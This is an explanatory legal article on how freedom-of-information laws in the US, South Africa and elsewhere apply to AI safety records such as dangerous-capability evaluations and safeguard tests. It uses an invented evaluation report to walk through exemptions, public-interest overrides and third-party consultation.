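# Public-interest overrides and third-party consultation in the disclosure of private AI safety records

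## What AI safety records are and how freedom-of-information requests work

AI safety records are documents in which the developers and testers of AI systems record how dangerous a system is, including what it can do, what went wrong in testing and whether its safeguards held. Developers give some of these records to governments. Once a public body has a copy, a journalist, a rival company or anyone else may be able to request it under a freedom-of-information (FOI) law, a statute that gives people a right to obtain records, usually from public bodies. FOI laws contain exemptions, which are grounds for withholding all or part of a record, and some of these protect business secrets and national security. Many also contain a public-interest override, a rule that requires or allows the release of exempt information when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest behind the exemption.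 The public body usually consults the company that supplied a record before releasing it.

The US Congress enacted the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in 1966. Virtually anyone can use it, for any reason, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Africa have similar laws. They differ from FOIA most sharply on the public-interest override, which FOIA lacks in any general form.

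### Kinds of record and who holds them

| Record | Contents | Usual holders |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Results of tests for abilities such as mounting cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon | The developer, plus any outside evaluator or government institute that ran the tests or received the results |
| Risk assessment | The developer's judgement of how likely and how serious the harms are, and whether to release the model | Often the developer alone; a regulator where the law requires a filing |
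| Incident report | An account of something that went wrong, in testing or in use | The developer; a regulator where reporting is compulsory |
| Safeguard test | Attempts to get past the refusals, filters and monitors that should block misuse | The developer, outside testers, sometimes a government institute |
| Correspondence with evaluators | Emails, drafts and comments on findings | Both ends of the exchange |

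Developers hold nearly all AI safety records. Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, hold what they wrote and what the developer showed them, often under a duty of confidence. Regulators receive records when a statute requires a filing. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, takes reports of critical safety incidents under a 2025 state law. A freedom-of-information request normally has to go to a public body that has the record, so a document that never left the company is much harder to obtain.

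In the United States the government institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in 2024, and a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described those partnerships as ongoing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI therefore has its own results from dozens of evaluations, and probably much of what the companies sent with the models.

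### The example report

An invented document makes the rules easier to follow. The example report is a 40-page evaluation that a developer made of a model before release and gave to a government testing institute under a voluntary agreement. It has four parts:

- **Part A** holds the finding that the model crossed a danger threshold, a level of capability at which the developer had said it would need stronger precautions.
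- **Part B** sets out the test methods and the prompts.
- **Part C** describes a weakness in the safeguards that the developer has not yet fixed.
- **Part D** gives the names of customers and a release date.

The person or organisation that asks for the record is the requester. The developer that gave the record to the public body is the submitter, though some laws call it the third party.

### Why people want these records out, and why others resist

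The case for release is strongest for part A. People who will live with a model have reason to know that it crossed a danger threshold and what the government did on learning of it. FOIA applies more directly to the government's response, since its aim, in the Supreme Court's words, is "to hold the governors accountable to the governed". *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) makes this kind of argument against a presidential order of June 2, 2026, which set up a voluntary pre-release review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Under that order, companies would presumably learn how their own models scored, while the public, academic researchers and many security staff at infrastructure companies would not. When the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four agencies for details of the review, it warned that the government could use the process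 to influence which models are released and who gets them (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*).

Developers' first objection is commercial. It is clearest for Part D, because a rival would like to have the customer list and, until the day of release, the release date. It is less clear for Part B. Good test methods cost money to develop, and some could count as trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Confidential commercial information is a wider class that covers business information its owner keeps private, whether or not it is a trade secret. Part A is difficult because news that a model is dangerous can cost its developer sales, and the requester is looking for that same news, so the information that harms the company also benefits the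 public.

Disclosure also raises security concerns, especially for part C. Anyone who read that part before the developer fixed the weakness could exploit it, and some of the prompts in part B might work as instructions for an attacker. Hickok accepts a version of this concern, agreeing that classifying the government's benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits it can and cannot detect. Officials went much further in June 2026, when they told CAISI, which had earlier published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the new order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A halt on all assessments also covers findings like those in part A, which are much less useful to an attacker.

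Disclosure could also discourage future submissions. Companies share information with CAISI voluntarily, and if the example report were released in full, another developer might send a less detailed one or none at all. The government would then know less about the models it worries about. Both sides can only guess how large this effect would be. But companies have their own reasons to want government testing, and OpenAI was among those that pressed the administration to preserve CAISI's power, according to the Hindustan Times article. The argument is much weaker where a law requires companies to file.

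### The stages of a request

The steps below are for FOIA requests. They come from the text of the Act on govinfo and, for the submitter's role, the Commerce Department's own rule. Other countries use a broadly similar process.

The requester writes to the agency and must "reasonably" describe the records. A request for "evaluation reports that company X gave CAISI in the first half of 2026" would probably be specific enough, but one for "everything about AI risk" would not. Reporters and non-commercial researchers pay only for copying, and the first hundred pages are free. Someone whose work is informing the public can ask for faster handling if the matter is urgent and concerns government activity, and the agency has ten days to answer.

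The agency then searches for the records. Courts ask whether the search was reasonably calculated to find all the relevant documents, according to *Litigation Considerations Part 2*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's guide. A requester cannot dictate the search terms, but the agency should be ready to explain why it did not use sensible ones.

An official checks the records found against FOIA's nine exemptions. For AI records, the most important exemptions cover classified information, commercial information and material that another statute keeps secret. Even when an exemption applies, since 2016 an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, a condition lawyers call "foreseeable harm", or if a law prohibits disclosure. An unclassified record must go to the requester unless an exemption covers it. In the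 TechRadar article, a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy of the pre-release review by saying, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". That is a fair defense of not publishing records voluntarily, but it doesn't justify refusing a FOIA request.

**Segregation.** When only part of a document is exempt, the agency must remove that part and release whatever it can reasonably separate from it. The agency must also mark how much it removed and under which exemption, unless the marking would itself do harm. Part A of the example report might be released even if parts B, C and D are all exempt. The report's layout starts to matter at this stage, because a finding in its own section is easier to release than one mixed into a description of the prompts.

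Where the law includes a public-interest override, the official next asks whether the public interest should override an exemption that applies. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Africa all have overrides, but their tests and gaps differ. FOIA uses the words "public interest" in its rule on fee waivers but has no general override, so an American requester who loses on the exemption and on foreseeable harm has no general right to argue that part A is too important to keep secret.

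Third-party consultation is the duty to notify those a disclosure would affect and hear their objections before deciding. It overlaps with the earlier steps because an agency often cannot tell whether information is confidential without asking. The Commerce Department's rule, *Confidential commercial information* in the eCFR, gives a company seven working days to object, or ten if it asks for more time. The company must identify the passages it wants withheld and explain why each one qualifies. If it does not reply, the department treats it as having no objection.

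The agency has 20 working days after receiving a request to decide whether to release the records, and can add ten more in unusual circumstances, such as when it needs to consult another agency. A refusal must include reasons and the names of the people responsible. If Commerce decides to release records over the developer's objection, it must give the developer its reasons and then wait at least seven working days. This gives the developer time to sue to stop the release, which is called a reverse-disclosure suit.

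A requester who disagrees with the agency's decision has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who has another 20 working days to decide. A separate federal office offers mediation.

**Court.** After that, or as soon as the agency misses a deadline, the requester can sue in a federal district court. A missed deadline does not by itself entitle the requester to the records. In the United Kingdom and Canada, an independent information commissioner reviews complaints before they go to court.

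### Who has to prove what

In court, the agency must prove that an exemption applies, and the judge decides the question afresh, without the deference that courts give most agency decisions. Judges defer more on national security, where they give substantial weight to an official's sworn account of the harm that disclosure could cause. Nearly all FOIA cases end without a trial, based on sworn written declarations that courts presume to be in good faith. If a declaration is detailed enough, a requester can't overcome it with only a suspicion that the agency is hiding something.

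A requester challenging a refusal has to argue about documents it has never seen. The D.C. Circuit addressed this problem in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had asked for the government's evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The government claimed three exemptions for the documents as a whole, supported by one official's affidavit that gave his conclusions but almost nothing about the contents. The trial court accepted the affidavit, but the D.C. Circuit sent the case back. It reasoned that agencies lose little by refusing and have an incentive to claim too much, since the judge then has to do the checking. The court required agencies to divide large documents into manageable parts and link each part to the exemption claimed for it.

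Lawyers call the resulting list a Vaughn index. It should show the requester and the judge why the agency claims each document or portion is exempt, and courts care more about that than about length or form. Courts accept codes and categories for similar records, and samples when there are many thousands of pages. Agencies can sometimes do without an index if their declarations are detailed enough. For the example report, a court should reject a single line reading "evaluation, 40 pages, commercial information". A proper index would have at least four entries, and the one for part A would have to explain what harm its release would do without revealing the finding.

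A recent index of AI records shows how little a requester may learn from one. On October 30, 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that all 30 records it had found on the pre-release review, 60 pages in total, were exempt in full. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), 28 of them were messages to AI companies about which "trusted partners" could use a model early, and the office withheld them on the ground that the names came from confidential customer lists, which is the part D argument. Grouping the 28 messages may well be acceptable, but a judge would have to read them to test the claim that not one sentence can be released separately.

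FOIA lets judges examine the records *in camera*, meaning in private, without the requester or the requester's lawyer. This includes classified records. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973) the Supreme Court had held that judges must accept an undisputed "secret" stamp without further inquiry. The next year Congress rewrote the Act so that judges could inspect records to test any claim of exemption, a change described in the opinion in *Ray v. Turner*, on Justia. The judge decides whether to look, and is more likely to do so when the agency's explanations are thin or the records few and short, according to FOIA Wiki's *In Camera Inspection*. The example report is short enough to read in an afternoon. Private inspection also suits part C because an agency sometimes cannot explain in public why a passage is secret without revealing the secret, a difficulty raised in the Department of Justice's *Approaching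 the Bench* (1980).

The drawback is that the judge reads the documents alone. A requester's expert might recognise that hackers already know about the weakness in part C, or that half the prompts in part B are already in published papers, but the expert never sees either part. The *Vaughn* court worried about this as well as about the amount of work, and suggested that a trial judge could appoint a special master to go through the documents. A special master works for the court, though, so there would still be no one reviewing the documents who would argue for release.

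## Records that only the company holds

Legislatures passed most FOI laws to let people check on their governments, and these laws cover only records that a public body holds or controls. They are unlikely to cover a risk assessment that a developer has shown to nobody outside the company. It is harder to decide whether they cover a company's record that a public body has paid for, read or relied on without keeping a copy.

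### When a private record becomes an agency record

The leading American case is *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). Private doctors and scientists had used federal grants to run a long study of diabetes treatments, and doctors who doubted its conclusions wanted the raw data. The department that funded the study had a right to see the data and could have taken permanent custody, but it never did. The U.S. Supreme Court held that data a private grantee generates, owns and possesses are not agency records when no agency has obtained copies. The Court reasoned that FOIA covers only what an agency has in fact obtained, even if the agency has a right to obtain more. The Food and Drug Administration had relied on the study when it proposed new drug labels, but that did not make the data agency records.

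Congress later gave the public access to some grant-funded research data, but only where the findings supported an agency action with the force of law. That access would not cover the results of tests that a company ran on its own model with its own money.

In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court ordered the Justice Department to give a publisher copies of the tax decisions that federal district courts had sent to the department. According to FOIA Wiki's *Records Subject to FOIA*, the resulting test is that the agency must have created or obtained the record and must control it when the request arrives. It does not matter who wrote the record, and the Court declined to make the answer depend on what the author intended. A developer therefore can't keep the example report out of FOIA by stamping "company property" on a copy that it gives to CAISI. The Justice Department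 reads the cases as creating a strong presumption that a record in an agency's possession is an agency record, even if someone else has a copy.

The presumption can fail, as it did in part in the D.C. Circuit's *United We Stand America, Inc. v. IRS* (2004), a dispute over a document that the IRS had written for a congressional committee. The trial court had called it a congressional record because the agency meant to give up control, could not use or dispose of the document freely, and kept it only for reference. The appeals court reversed and protected only the passages that would reveal the committee's confidential request. A developer could try to meet the trial court's factors by lending the institute its report under an agreement that forbids copying or sharing it. But the institute would be using the report for its ordinary work, which counts in favour of agency control, and a company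 doesn't have Congress's special claim to keep its papers out of FOIA.

FOIA's definition of a record also includes information that an entity under government contract maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". This covers CAISI files that a contractor stores, but not files that a developer keeps for itself, even if the developer also sells software to the government. For records held by a testing firm that CAISI hired, a requester would do better to cite *Burka v. HHS* (1996), in which the D.C. Circuit treated a contractor's data tapes as agency records because the agency had closely supervised the research.

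Under the United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public authority holds information if it has the information for its own purposes or if someone else holds it on the authority's behalf. If the government's AI Security Institute paid a laboratory to run tests and store the results for it, the Act would cover those results. It would not cover the developer's internal evaluations, which the developer keeps for itself. If the Institute merely stored a sealed backup for a developer, it would not hold the contents for the purposes of the Act, but it would be hard for it to argue this once its staff had used them in an evaluation.

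### Reading a file without taking a copy

If a government evaluator reads the example report on the developer's own system and takes no copy, the agency has not obtained the report under *Forsham*, even though it could have asked for the report and may base its advice on it. British law probably gives the same result, because the developer still holds the report for its own purposes. A request for the report would fail before anyone considered an exemption.

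However, if the evaluator writes a memo back at the office saying that the model crossed a danger threshold, the agency has created a record. A request for that memo could reveal the substance of part A, though the agency may still claim an exemption for it.

Notes that she types into the developer's system are a harder case, because an agency employee wrote them but the agency may not be able to retrieve them. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2016), the D.C. Circuit refused to let an agency head avoid FOIA by keeping work emails on a private organisation's account. A court might apply the same reasoning to the notes, though the official in that case could open the account at any time.

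Evaluators have good security reasons to read files in place, particularly when the files describe an unfixed weakness. Reading in place is also an easy way to keep a report beyond the reach of FOIA, and the public cannot tell which reason mattered more. A requester who suspects the aim was to avoid FOIA can ask for the evaluators' notes, their messages to the company and the agreement that set the terms of access, all of which the agency probably has.

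### South Africa's right to private records

South Africa's *Promotion of Access to Information Act, 2000* avoids the control problem by applying to companies directly, so it covers records the government has never seen. The country's constitution gives everyone access to information that the state holds, and to information that another person holds if it is needed to exercise or protect a right. The Act counts any existing or former company as a "private body". Section 50 entitles a requester to a private body's record if the record is "required for the exercise or protection of any rights", the requester has followed the procedure, and no ground for refusal applies.

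The main obstacle for requesters in South Africa is having to show that a private company's record is "required" to exercise or protect a right, a test that does not apply to requests to public bodies. The request form must name the right and explain why the record is necessary for it. In *Clutchco v Davis* (2005), the Supreme Court of Appeal held that "required" means reasonably required, which calls for a substantial advantage or some element of need, and refused a shareholder's request for a company's accounting records.

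The Information Regulator (2026), the country's enforcement body, has since read the condition more generously. In May 2026 it ordered Sibanye-Stillwater, a mining company, to release annual reports on whether the company had kept its promises to workers and nearby communities. A university law clinic had requested the reports, citing rights to information, research, a protected environment and fair administration. The Regulator described the clinic's statement of purpose as poor but accepted the request, assuming that the research would serve the communities' rights. Sibanye had refused on commercial grounds, but the Regulator's investigators found that it had not produced enough evidence to justify the refusal.

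The clinic could point to promises that were already public and binding, and to mining law that required the company to report on them. Someone requesting records of an AI evaluation might not have that advantage. If the developer ran a safety test voluntarily, the requester would have no similar duty to point to and would have to connect the test to a right some other way.

### The override that binds the company

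In South Africa, once a requester has shown a right, the company can still refuse on grounds that include trade secrets and commercial harm. Section 68, the commercial ground, has an exception for product test results that would reveal a serious public safety risk. Section 70 adds a public-interest override, which requires the head of a private body to release an otherwise protected record if both the record would reveal evidence of either a substantial breach of the law or an "imminent and serious public safety or environmental risk", and the public interest in disclosure clearly outweighs the harm that the exemption guards against. Public bodies have a nearly identical duty.

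The "head" of a company is its chief executive or someone the chief executive authorises. The head of the company that built the model would therefore be the first to decide whether the example report shows a danger to the public. The requester can then complain to the Regulator or go to court.

Several words in section 70 would be hard to apply in an AI case. The Act defines a public safety risk to include harm associated with a product or service "available to the public". The example report describes a model before release, so the developer could argue that the definition did not yet apply, though that argument would fail once the model launched. The "imminent" requirement is harder to meet. Part A records what the model could help someone do, and the developer would reply that its safeguards prevent it. Part C best answers that reply because it describes a way past the safeguards, but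 releasing it would also do the most damage. The Act allows a company to protect the security of computer systems, and section 70 can override that protection too. A sensible decision might disclose that a serious weakness exists but withhold the description of it.

Because the developer is the one answering the request here, the "third party" it must consult under sections 71 to 73 is anyone else with an interest in the record, such as a customer named in part D or an outside evaluator whose confidential comments appear in it. For private records the term includes public bodies, so a government institute could object to a developer's release of the institute's own test results. Those notified have 21 days to respond, according to the Information Regulator's text of section 72. The matching rules for public bodies allow 21 days to notify third parties, 30 more to decide, and another 30 before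 release so that a third party can complain or sue. A requester could wait about 80 days even if everyone met the deadlines.

### Kenya, India and Washington State

Kenya's Access to Information Act of 2016 also entitles citizens to privately held information that they need to exercise or protect a right. Its definition of a private body covers companies that receive public money, perform public functions, or hold information of significant public interest because of its bearing on human rights, the environment, or public health and safety. An AI evaluation fits that last description fairly well.

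India's Right to Information Act of 2005 defines information to include material about a private body that a public authority can access under any other law. In the *Forsham* situation, where an agency could have taken the data but had not, an Indian requester would have an argument for disclosure, though the courts have not settled how strong it is. The Indian Supreme Court said in 2011 that an authority has no duty to collect information it does not have and need not keep, but in 2013 it said that a registrar of cooperative societies could have to gather information from a society as far as the law allowed. India's computer emergency response team has legal power to demand cybersecurity information from companies, but in 2023 the government exempted the team from most of the Act.

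At least one American state lets the public request a narrow set of records directly from companies. Washington requires sellers of political advertising to give details of the buyers, costs and audiences to anyone who asks, and the requester doesn't have to show a right. A judge found 822 violations by Meta, and in June 2026 a divided state supreme court left in place a penalty of over $35 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *WA Supreme Court upholds $35M fine against Meta*. Meta (2026) has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to strike the law down under the First Amendment. It argues that the burden has driven platforms out of political advertising in the state and that only three people made requests to it between 2018 and 2021. If the Court takes the case, its ruling will matter to any state considering a similar law for AI safety records, though political speech has stronger protection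 than most commercial information.

### Requests to a foreign AI developer

Leading AI developers are mostly American or Chinese, so a South African requester would probably have to write to a company abroad. The nearest precedents are requests to social media and search companies. Before the 2024 election, the Campaign for Free Expression, a South African non-profit, asked Meta, Google, X and TikTok what they were doing to prevent election interference. All four rejected its formal requests, saying they were not based in South Africa, according to the Press Council's *Investigation launched into Meta's attempt to avoid South African law* (2024). The records at issue in the complaints against Meta, Google and X included risk assessments of the election's integrity, which are fairly similar to the AI records in part A.

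In a letter seen by TechCentral, Meta's lawyers wrote that the Act did not apply because the company was a Delaware corporation with no legal presence in South Africa. The Regulator rejected this argument in its preliminary investigation and found that, on the face of it, the campaign had a right to the information. That finding did not produce the records, and more than a year later, in November 2025, the Regulator's chair, Pansy Tlakula, was still describing a "battle" with Google and Meta. According to Moonstone's *Information Regulator turns to SAPS over PAIA non-compliance*, Tlakula had sought a legal opinion on jurisdiction and would go to court if the prospects were good.

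The law firm Michalsons argues that the Act applies to a foreign company whose conduct affects rights in South Africa, such as a technology company serving South Africans. The firm sells advice on complying with the Act, so it has an interest in a broad reading, but its argument is reasonable, and the Act's definition of a private body doesn't require local registration. The Act also gives jurisdiction to courts where the requester lives, so the requester doesn't have to find a local head office. This provision doesn't settle whether those courts can bind a company with no presence in South Africa. New court rules take effect on December 11, 2026, and set a 180-day limit for applications, according to ENSafrica's *Going To Court Over Access To Information* (2026).

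A local subsidiary makes the company easier to find but may not have the record. The Act covers records in a body's possession or under its control, and a sales office in Johannesburg is unlikely to control evaluations that a safety team keeps in California. Kenyan courts have been willing to hear claims against Meta itself from content moderators and from people who blame Facebook for violence in Ethiopia. Those cases make Kenya a plausible place to seek records from a foreign parent company, although they weren't about access to information.

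Showing a right may be easier than establishing jurisdiction. The campaign relied on the right to vote. Someone who lost money to a fraud carried out with an AI model could argue that the example report would show whether they should sue the developer. It would help to ask before suing, because the Act does not apply to records requested for a lawsuit already under way if other rules provide for their production. A journalist with a general interest in AI risk has a weaker claim under *Clutchco*, though the Regulator's treatment of research in the Sibanye case would help.

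A request would most likely fail at enforcement. The Regulator cannot fine a company for ignoring an order under the Act. It has to open a criminal case against the responsible officer, who faces up to three years in prison, and police are often unfamiliar with the offence, according to Moonstone's *Information Regulator sounds alarm over data breaches* (2026). Even South African institutions have challenged the Regulator's decisions, including Sibanye and the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, which the Regulator had ordered to release trading records. A criminal complaint in Pretoria would have little effect on a chief executive in San Francisco unless the company had staff or plans in South Africa. The Regulator also has neither the power nor the wish to ban companies that do not comply, according to Goba's *Information Regulator says it's powerless against non-compliant social media companies*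 (2024).

The Regulator is more effective under South Africa's privacy law, which allows fines. WhatsApp went to court over an order under that law, then settled and agreed to give South African users clearer information (Mawson, *SA's information watchdog takes on 'Big Tech'*, 2025). The Regulator now wants similar powers for access requests. It has also proposed a power to release a record itself if an institution ignores an order for 180 days (Werksmans, *The regulator is watching*, 2026). That would help only if the Regulator already had a copy, and a foreign developer that denies its jurisdiction is unlikely to send one.

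## The confidentiality exemptions a request must get past

When a public body holds a copy of a developer's safety record, it is most likely to refuse a request on the ground that the record contains the company's confidential business information. In the United States, Exemption 4 of FOIA covers trade secrets. It also covers commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person (companies count) and that is confidential or legally privileged. The agency must show that the information falls into one of these categories and, unless another law forbids disclosure, that there is foreseeable harm from disclosing it.

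### Trade secrets

"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning under FOIA than it does in business. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the D.C. Circuit limited the term to "a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that is used to make or process goods and that took innovation or substantial effort to develop. The court held that reports of patients' bad reactions to implanted eye lenses were not trade secrets because they had little to do with making the lenses. In 2001 it reached the same result for the physical and performance characteristics of airbags.

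Developers who want to keep safety records confidential can now cite a ruling about beef. Tyson Foods asked the Agriculture Department's food safety service to approve a "climate friendly" label, and the Environmental Working Group, a non-profit, requested the supporting documents. The service withheld Tyson's method for counting greenhouse gas emissions and a table showing where in production they arose. The group argued that these documents only measured the beef's effect on the climate. Judge Amit Mehta disagreed in August 2026, in an opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). He accepted a Tyson executive's account that the company could not make the product without the method and the table, and he contrasted them with "post-production data about the product's efficacy or safety".

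Part A of the example report, the finding that the model crossed a danger threshold, is very close to the airbag data. It describes what the product does and leaves out how the developer made it. Whether the test methods and prompts in part B describe a production process depends on how the developer used them. If the developer ran the same tests throughout training and changed the model in response, it could say, as Tyson did, that the tests were part of production. If it ran them once on a finished model, that argument is weak. Part C, the unfixed weakness, is mostly performance data too, though a passage explaining how the developer built its filters might qualify. The customer names and release date in part D do not describe a production process.

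### What makes information commercial

Most claims over AI safety records will therefore depend on the second route, which first requires that the information be commercial. The most useful recent account of this requirement is Judge Johnstone's 2025 opinion in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, written for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A non-profit newsroom had requested reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity. The department released the reports of contractors that did not object and withheld 16,755 reports filed by the 4,141 that did.

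The court ordered the reports released. It held that information is commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. Allied Universal, a security company, had argued that the number of guards it employs determines how many hours of guarding it can sell. The court replied that sales also depend on wages, schedules and overheads, none of which appeared in the reports, so the link was too indirect. DHL and others argued that diverse workforces perform better, and the court rejected that argument for the same reason.

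The ruling took effect when the Ninth Circuit issued its mandate on December 29, 2025, and the trial court then approved a schedule for the department to release the contractors' reports during February 2026, according to Seyfarth's *Federal Contractor EEO‑1 Reports Set for February Release After FOIA Litigation* (2026). The parties were still arguing about companies that turned out not to be federal contractors.

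The decision would help someone who wanted to know how many people a developer employs on safety, but it would help much less with a request for part A. The court's examples of commercial information include records of a product's health and safety experience. The D.C. Circuit's examples, which Mehta repeated in the beef case, include nuclear plant safety reports from an industry consortium and a company's reports on its product's "favorable or unfavorable attributes". A finding that a model is dangerous describes an unfavorable attribute of a product the developer sells.

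One part of the reasoning does count against developers. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's order to release the workforce data but rejected the judge's reason, which was that the data had no commercial value. It said that a risk of commercial repercussions is neither necessary nor sufficient to make information commercial. A developer therefore can't make an internal email about staff morale commercial by predicting that customers would leave if they read it.

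The author's status does not settle the question either, because "commercial" describes the information, not its supplier. If METR, a non-profit, evaluated a model that a company sells, the findings would probably be as commercial as the nuclear consortium's reports. An academic's plan for a future experiment might not be commercial, because the D.C. Circuit has treated the research designs of a scientist who was not in business as non-commercial.

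### Information the government made itself

Exemption 4 covers only information that an agency obtained from someone outside the federal government. Nobody disputed that the papers in the beef case met this requirement, because Tyson had written them. The requirement could matter a great deal for the dozens of evaluations that CAISI has run itself.

In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), the Second Circuit ordered the release of details of emergency loans to banks because the Federal Reserve had created the information by approving the loans, not obtained it from the borrowers. The Sixth Circuit considered the same issue in a dispute over a federal power company's records and held that the agency should not have used Exemption 4 to withhold the substance of some documents, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Energy & Policy Inst. v. Tennessee Valley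 Auth*.

If CAISI's staff wrote the prompts, ran the tests and recorded that a model crossed a danger threshold, a requester has a good argument that CAISI generated the finding. The developer would answer that it supplied the model, often an unreleased version with its safeguards removed, and that the results describe only what it supplied. That answer has some force for passages that repeat what the company told CAISI about how the model works, but less for the scores, which nobody had until CAISI ran the tests. This dispute does not arise for the example report, because the developer wrote all of it. A requester who can should therefore ask for the government's own results as well as the company's report.

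### Confidential information after *Argus Leader*

For decades, courts followed *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), which treated information as confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would probably substantially harm the supplying company's competitive position.

The Supreme Court ended that approach in a case about food stamps. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop received from the program. The trial court found that the shops would probably suffer some commercial harm but not "substantial" harm, and ordered release, according to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020). The department chose not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association did. It lost in the Eighth Circuit but won 6–3 in the Supreme Court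 on June 24, 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show Substantial Competitive Harm* (2019) explains that the majority found no basis in the statute's words for requiring competitive harm. Justice Breyer, writing for the three justices in the minority, would have dropped the word "substantial" but still required genuine harm to the owner's business.

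The Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) describes the Supreme Court's new test, under which information is confidential "at least where" its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The first condition is necessary, but the words "at least where" leave open whether the second is.

The open question of whether confidentiality requires a promise of secrecy has had little effect so far on voluntary submissions in Washington, D.C., where requesters file many of these lawsuits. When the Environmental Working Group argued that nobody had promised Tyson secrecy, Mehta answered that neither the Supreme Court nor the D.C. Circuit requires a promise, and that trial judges there do not ask for one when a company submits information voluntarily. They follow *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992),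 which protects voluntary submissions of a kind the supplier would not customarily release to the public. The example report is a voluntary submission, and an agreement with CAISI would very likely include a promise of confidentiality anyway.

The question matters more for reports that a law requires. Justice Department guidance from 2019 advises agencies that information is not confidential if the government indicated at the time of submission that it would disclose the information. A regulator that wants the option of publishing findings like part A should therefore say so when it sets up the filing, before the first report arrives.

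A requester's best argument on part A may be that the company does not customarily keep such findings private. Leading developers commonly publish a document with each major model, often called a system card, that summarises its dangerous-capability tests. A company that has announced whether each of its last four models crossed a threshold will find it awkward to swear that it customarily keeps those findings private. It could reply that it announces them at launch, in words it chooses, and keeps the underlying report to itself. That reply is strong for most of part B, and for part A until launch.

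### Foreseeable harm

Harm still matters after *Argus Leader*. The newspaper made its request before the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 introduced the foreseeable-harm condition, so the decision did not apply it. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about drug approval records, the Second Circuit read Exemption 4 as protecting the submitter's commercial or financial interests. Under that reading, an agency must show that disclosure would foreseeably harm the company's business, although the harm no longer has to be substantial. In the workforce case, the Ninth Circuit did not decide which interests the exemption protects or whether the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, excuses agencies from showing harm at all.

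The agency must explain the harm specifically. In the beef case, Tyson's executive described how a rival could use the emissions method to copy the program without paying to develop it, and separately explained the harm from releasing the table. Mehta found this specific enough. By then, Tyson had settled another lawsuit by agreeing that for five years it would not make certain climate claims without expert support. Mehta held that the settlement made no difference, partly because an agency judges harm when it makes its decision and cannot be expected to foresee later events.

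Under that timing rule, if CAISI refuses a request for the example report in March because the model is unreleased, and the developer launches the model in May, the launch may not help the requester in a lawsuit over the March refusal. A new request would be quicker, and the agency would have to reconsider the harm on the new facts.

Mehta declined to decide whether damage to reputation counts, which is the harm a developer would fear most from the release of part A. The D.C. Circuit said in a footnote to its 1983 lens decision that competitive harm means harm from a rival's use of the information and does not include embarrassing publicity. The court was interpreting the old test, so the footnote may not limit the harms an agency can rely on under the 2016 Act. If it does, an agency that withheld part A would need to explain how a competitor could use the finding, which is harder than explaining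 why the developer would dislike the publicity.

### The two Tesla cases

The two closest precedents for AI safety records are cases in which judges applied these rules to safety data from software that drives cars. Both involved Tesla and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety.

In *Greenspan v. DOT*, Greenspan requested records of NHTSA's oversight of Tesla. The agency withheld technical information that Tesla had supplied, along with its own staff's discussions about whether and how to investigate. In September 2025 Judge Dabney Friedrich ruled for the agency on every point, according to the Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025). A Tesla engineering director had sworn that the company treats such information as proprietary and makes outside consultants sign nondisclosure agreements, and NHTSA had promised to keep it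 private. Greenspan disputed neither point but argued that similar information had reached the public through leaks and news stories.

Friedrich held that a requester must identify the specific information withheld and show that it is already public through an official disclosure. Similar public information is not enough. She also accepted that public material can make a release more harmful, because a rival could combine the two. NHTSA's declaration had sorted the documents into dozens of categories and linked each to a particular harm, which is the kind of detail courts want. The agency had missed its own deadline for ruling on Tesla's confidentiality requests, but Friedrich found that Tesla kept its protection despite the delay.

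A requester seeking part A could avoid Greenspan's mistake by disputing the company's custom directly and using its published system cards as evidence. For part C, however, even accurate rumours among hackers about a weakness would not count as official disclosure.

Friedrich also upheld the withholding of the staff discussions under Exemption 5, which protects an agency's internal debate before it makes a decision. NHTSA had explained that its staff would be less candid about safety investigations if they expected their discussions to be published. The same exemption could cover a memo that a government evaluator writes after reading a developer's files about its own system. It protects opinions and recommendations more readily than facts, so a statement that the model crossed a threshold would be easier to obtain than the evaluator's advice about what to do next.

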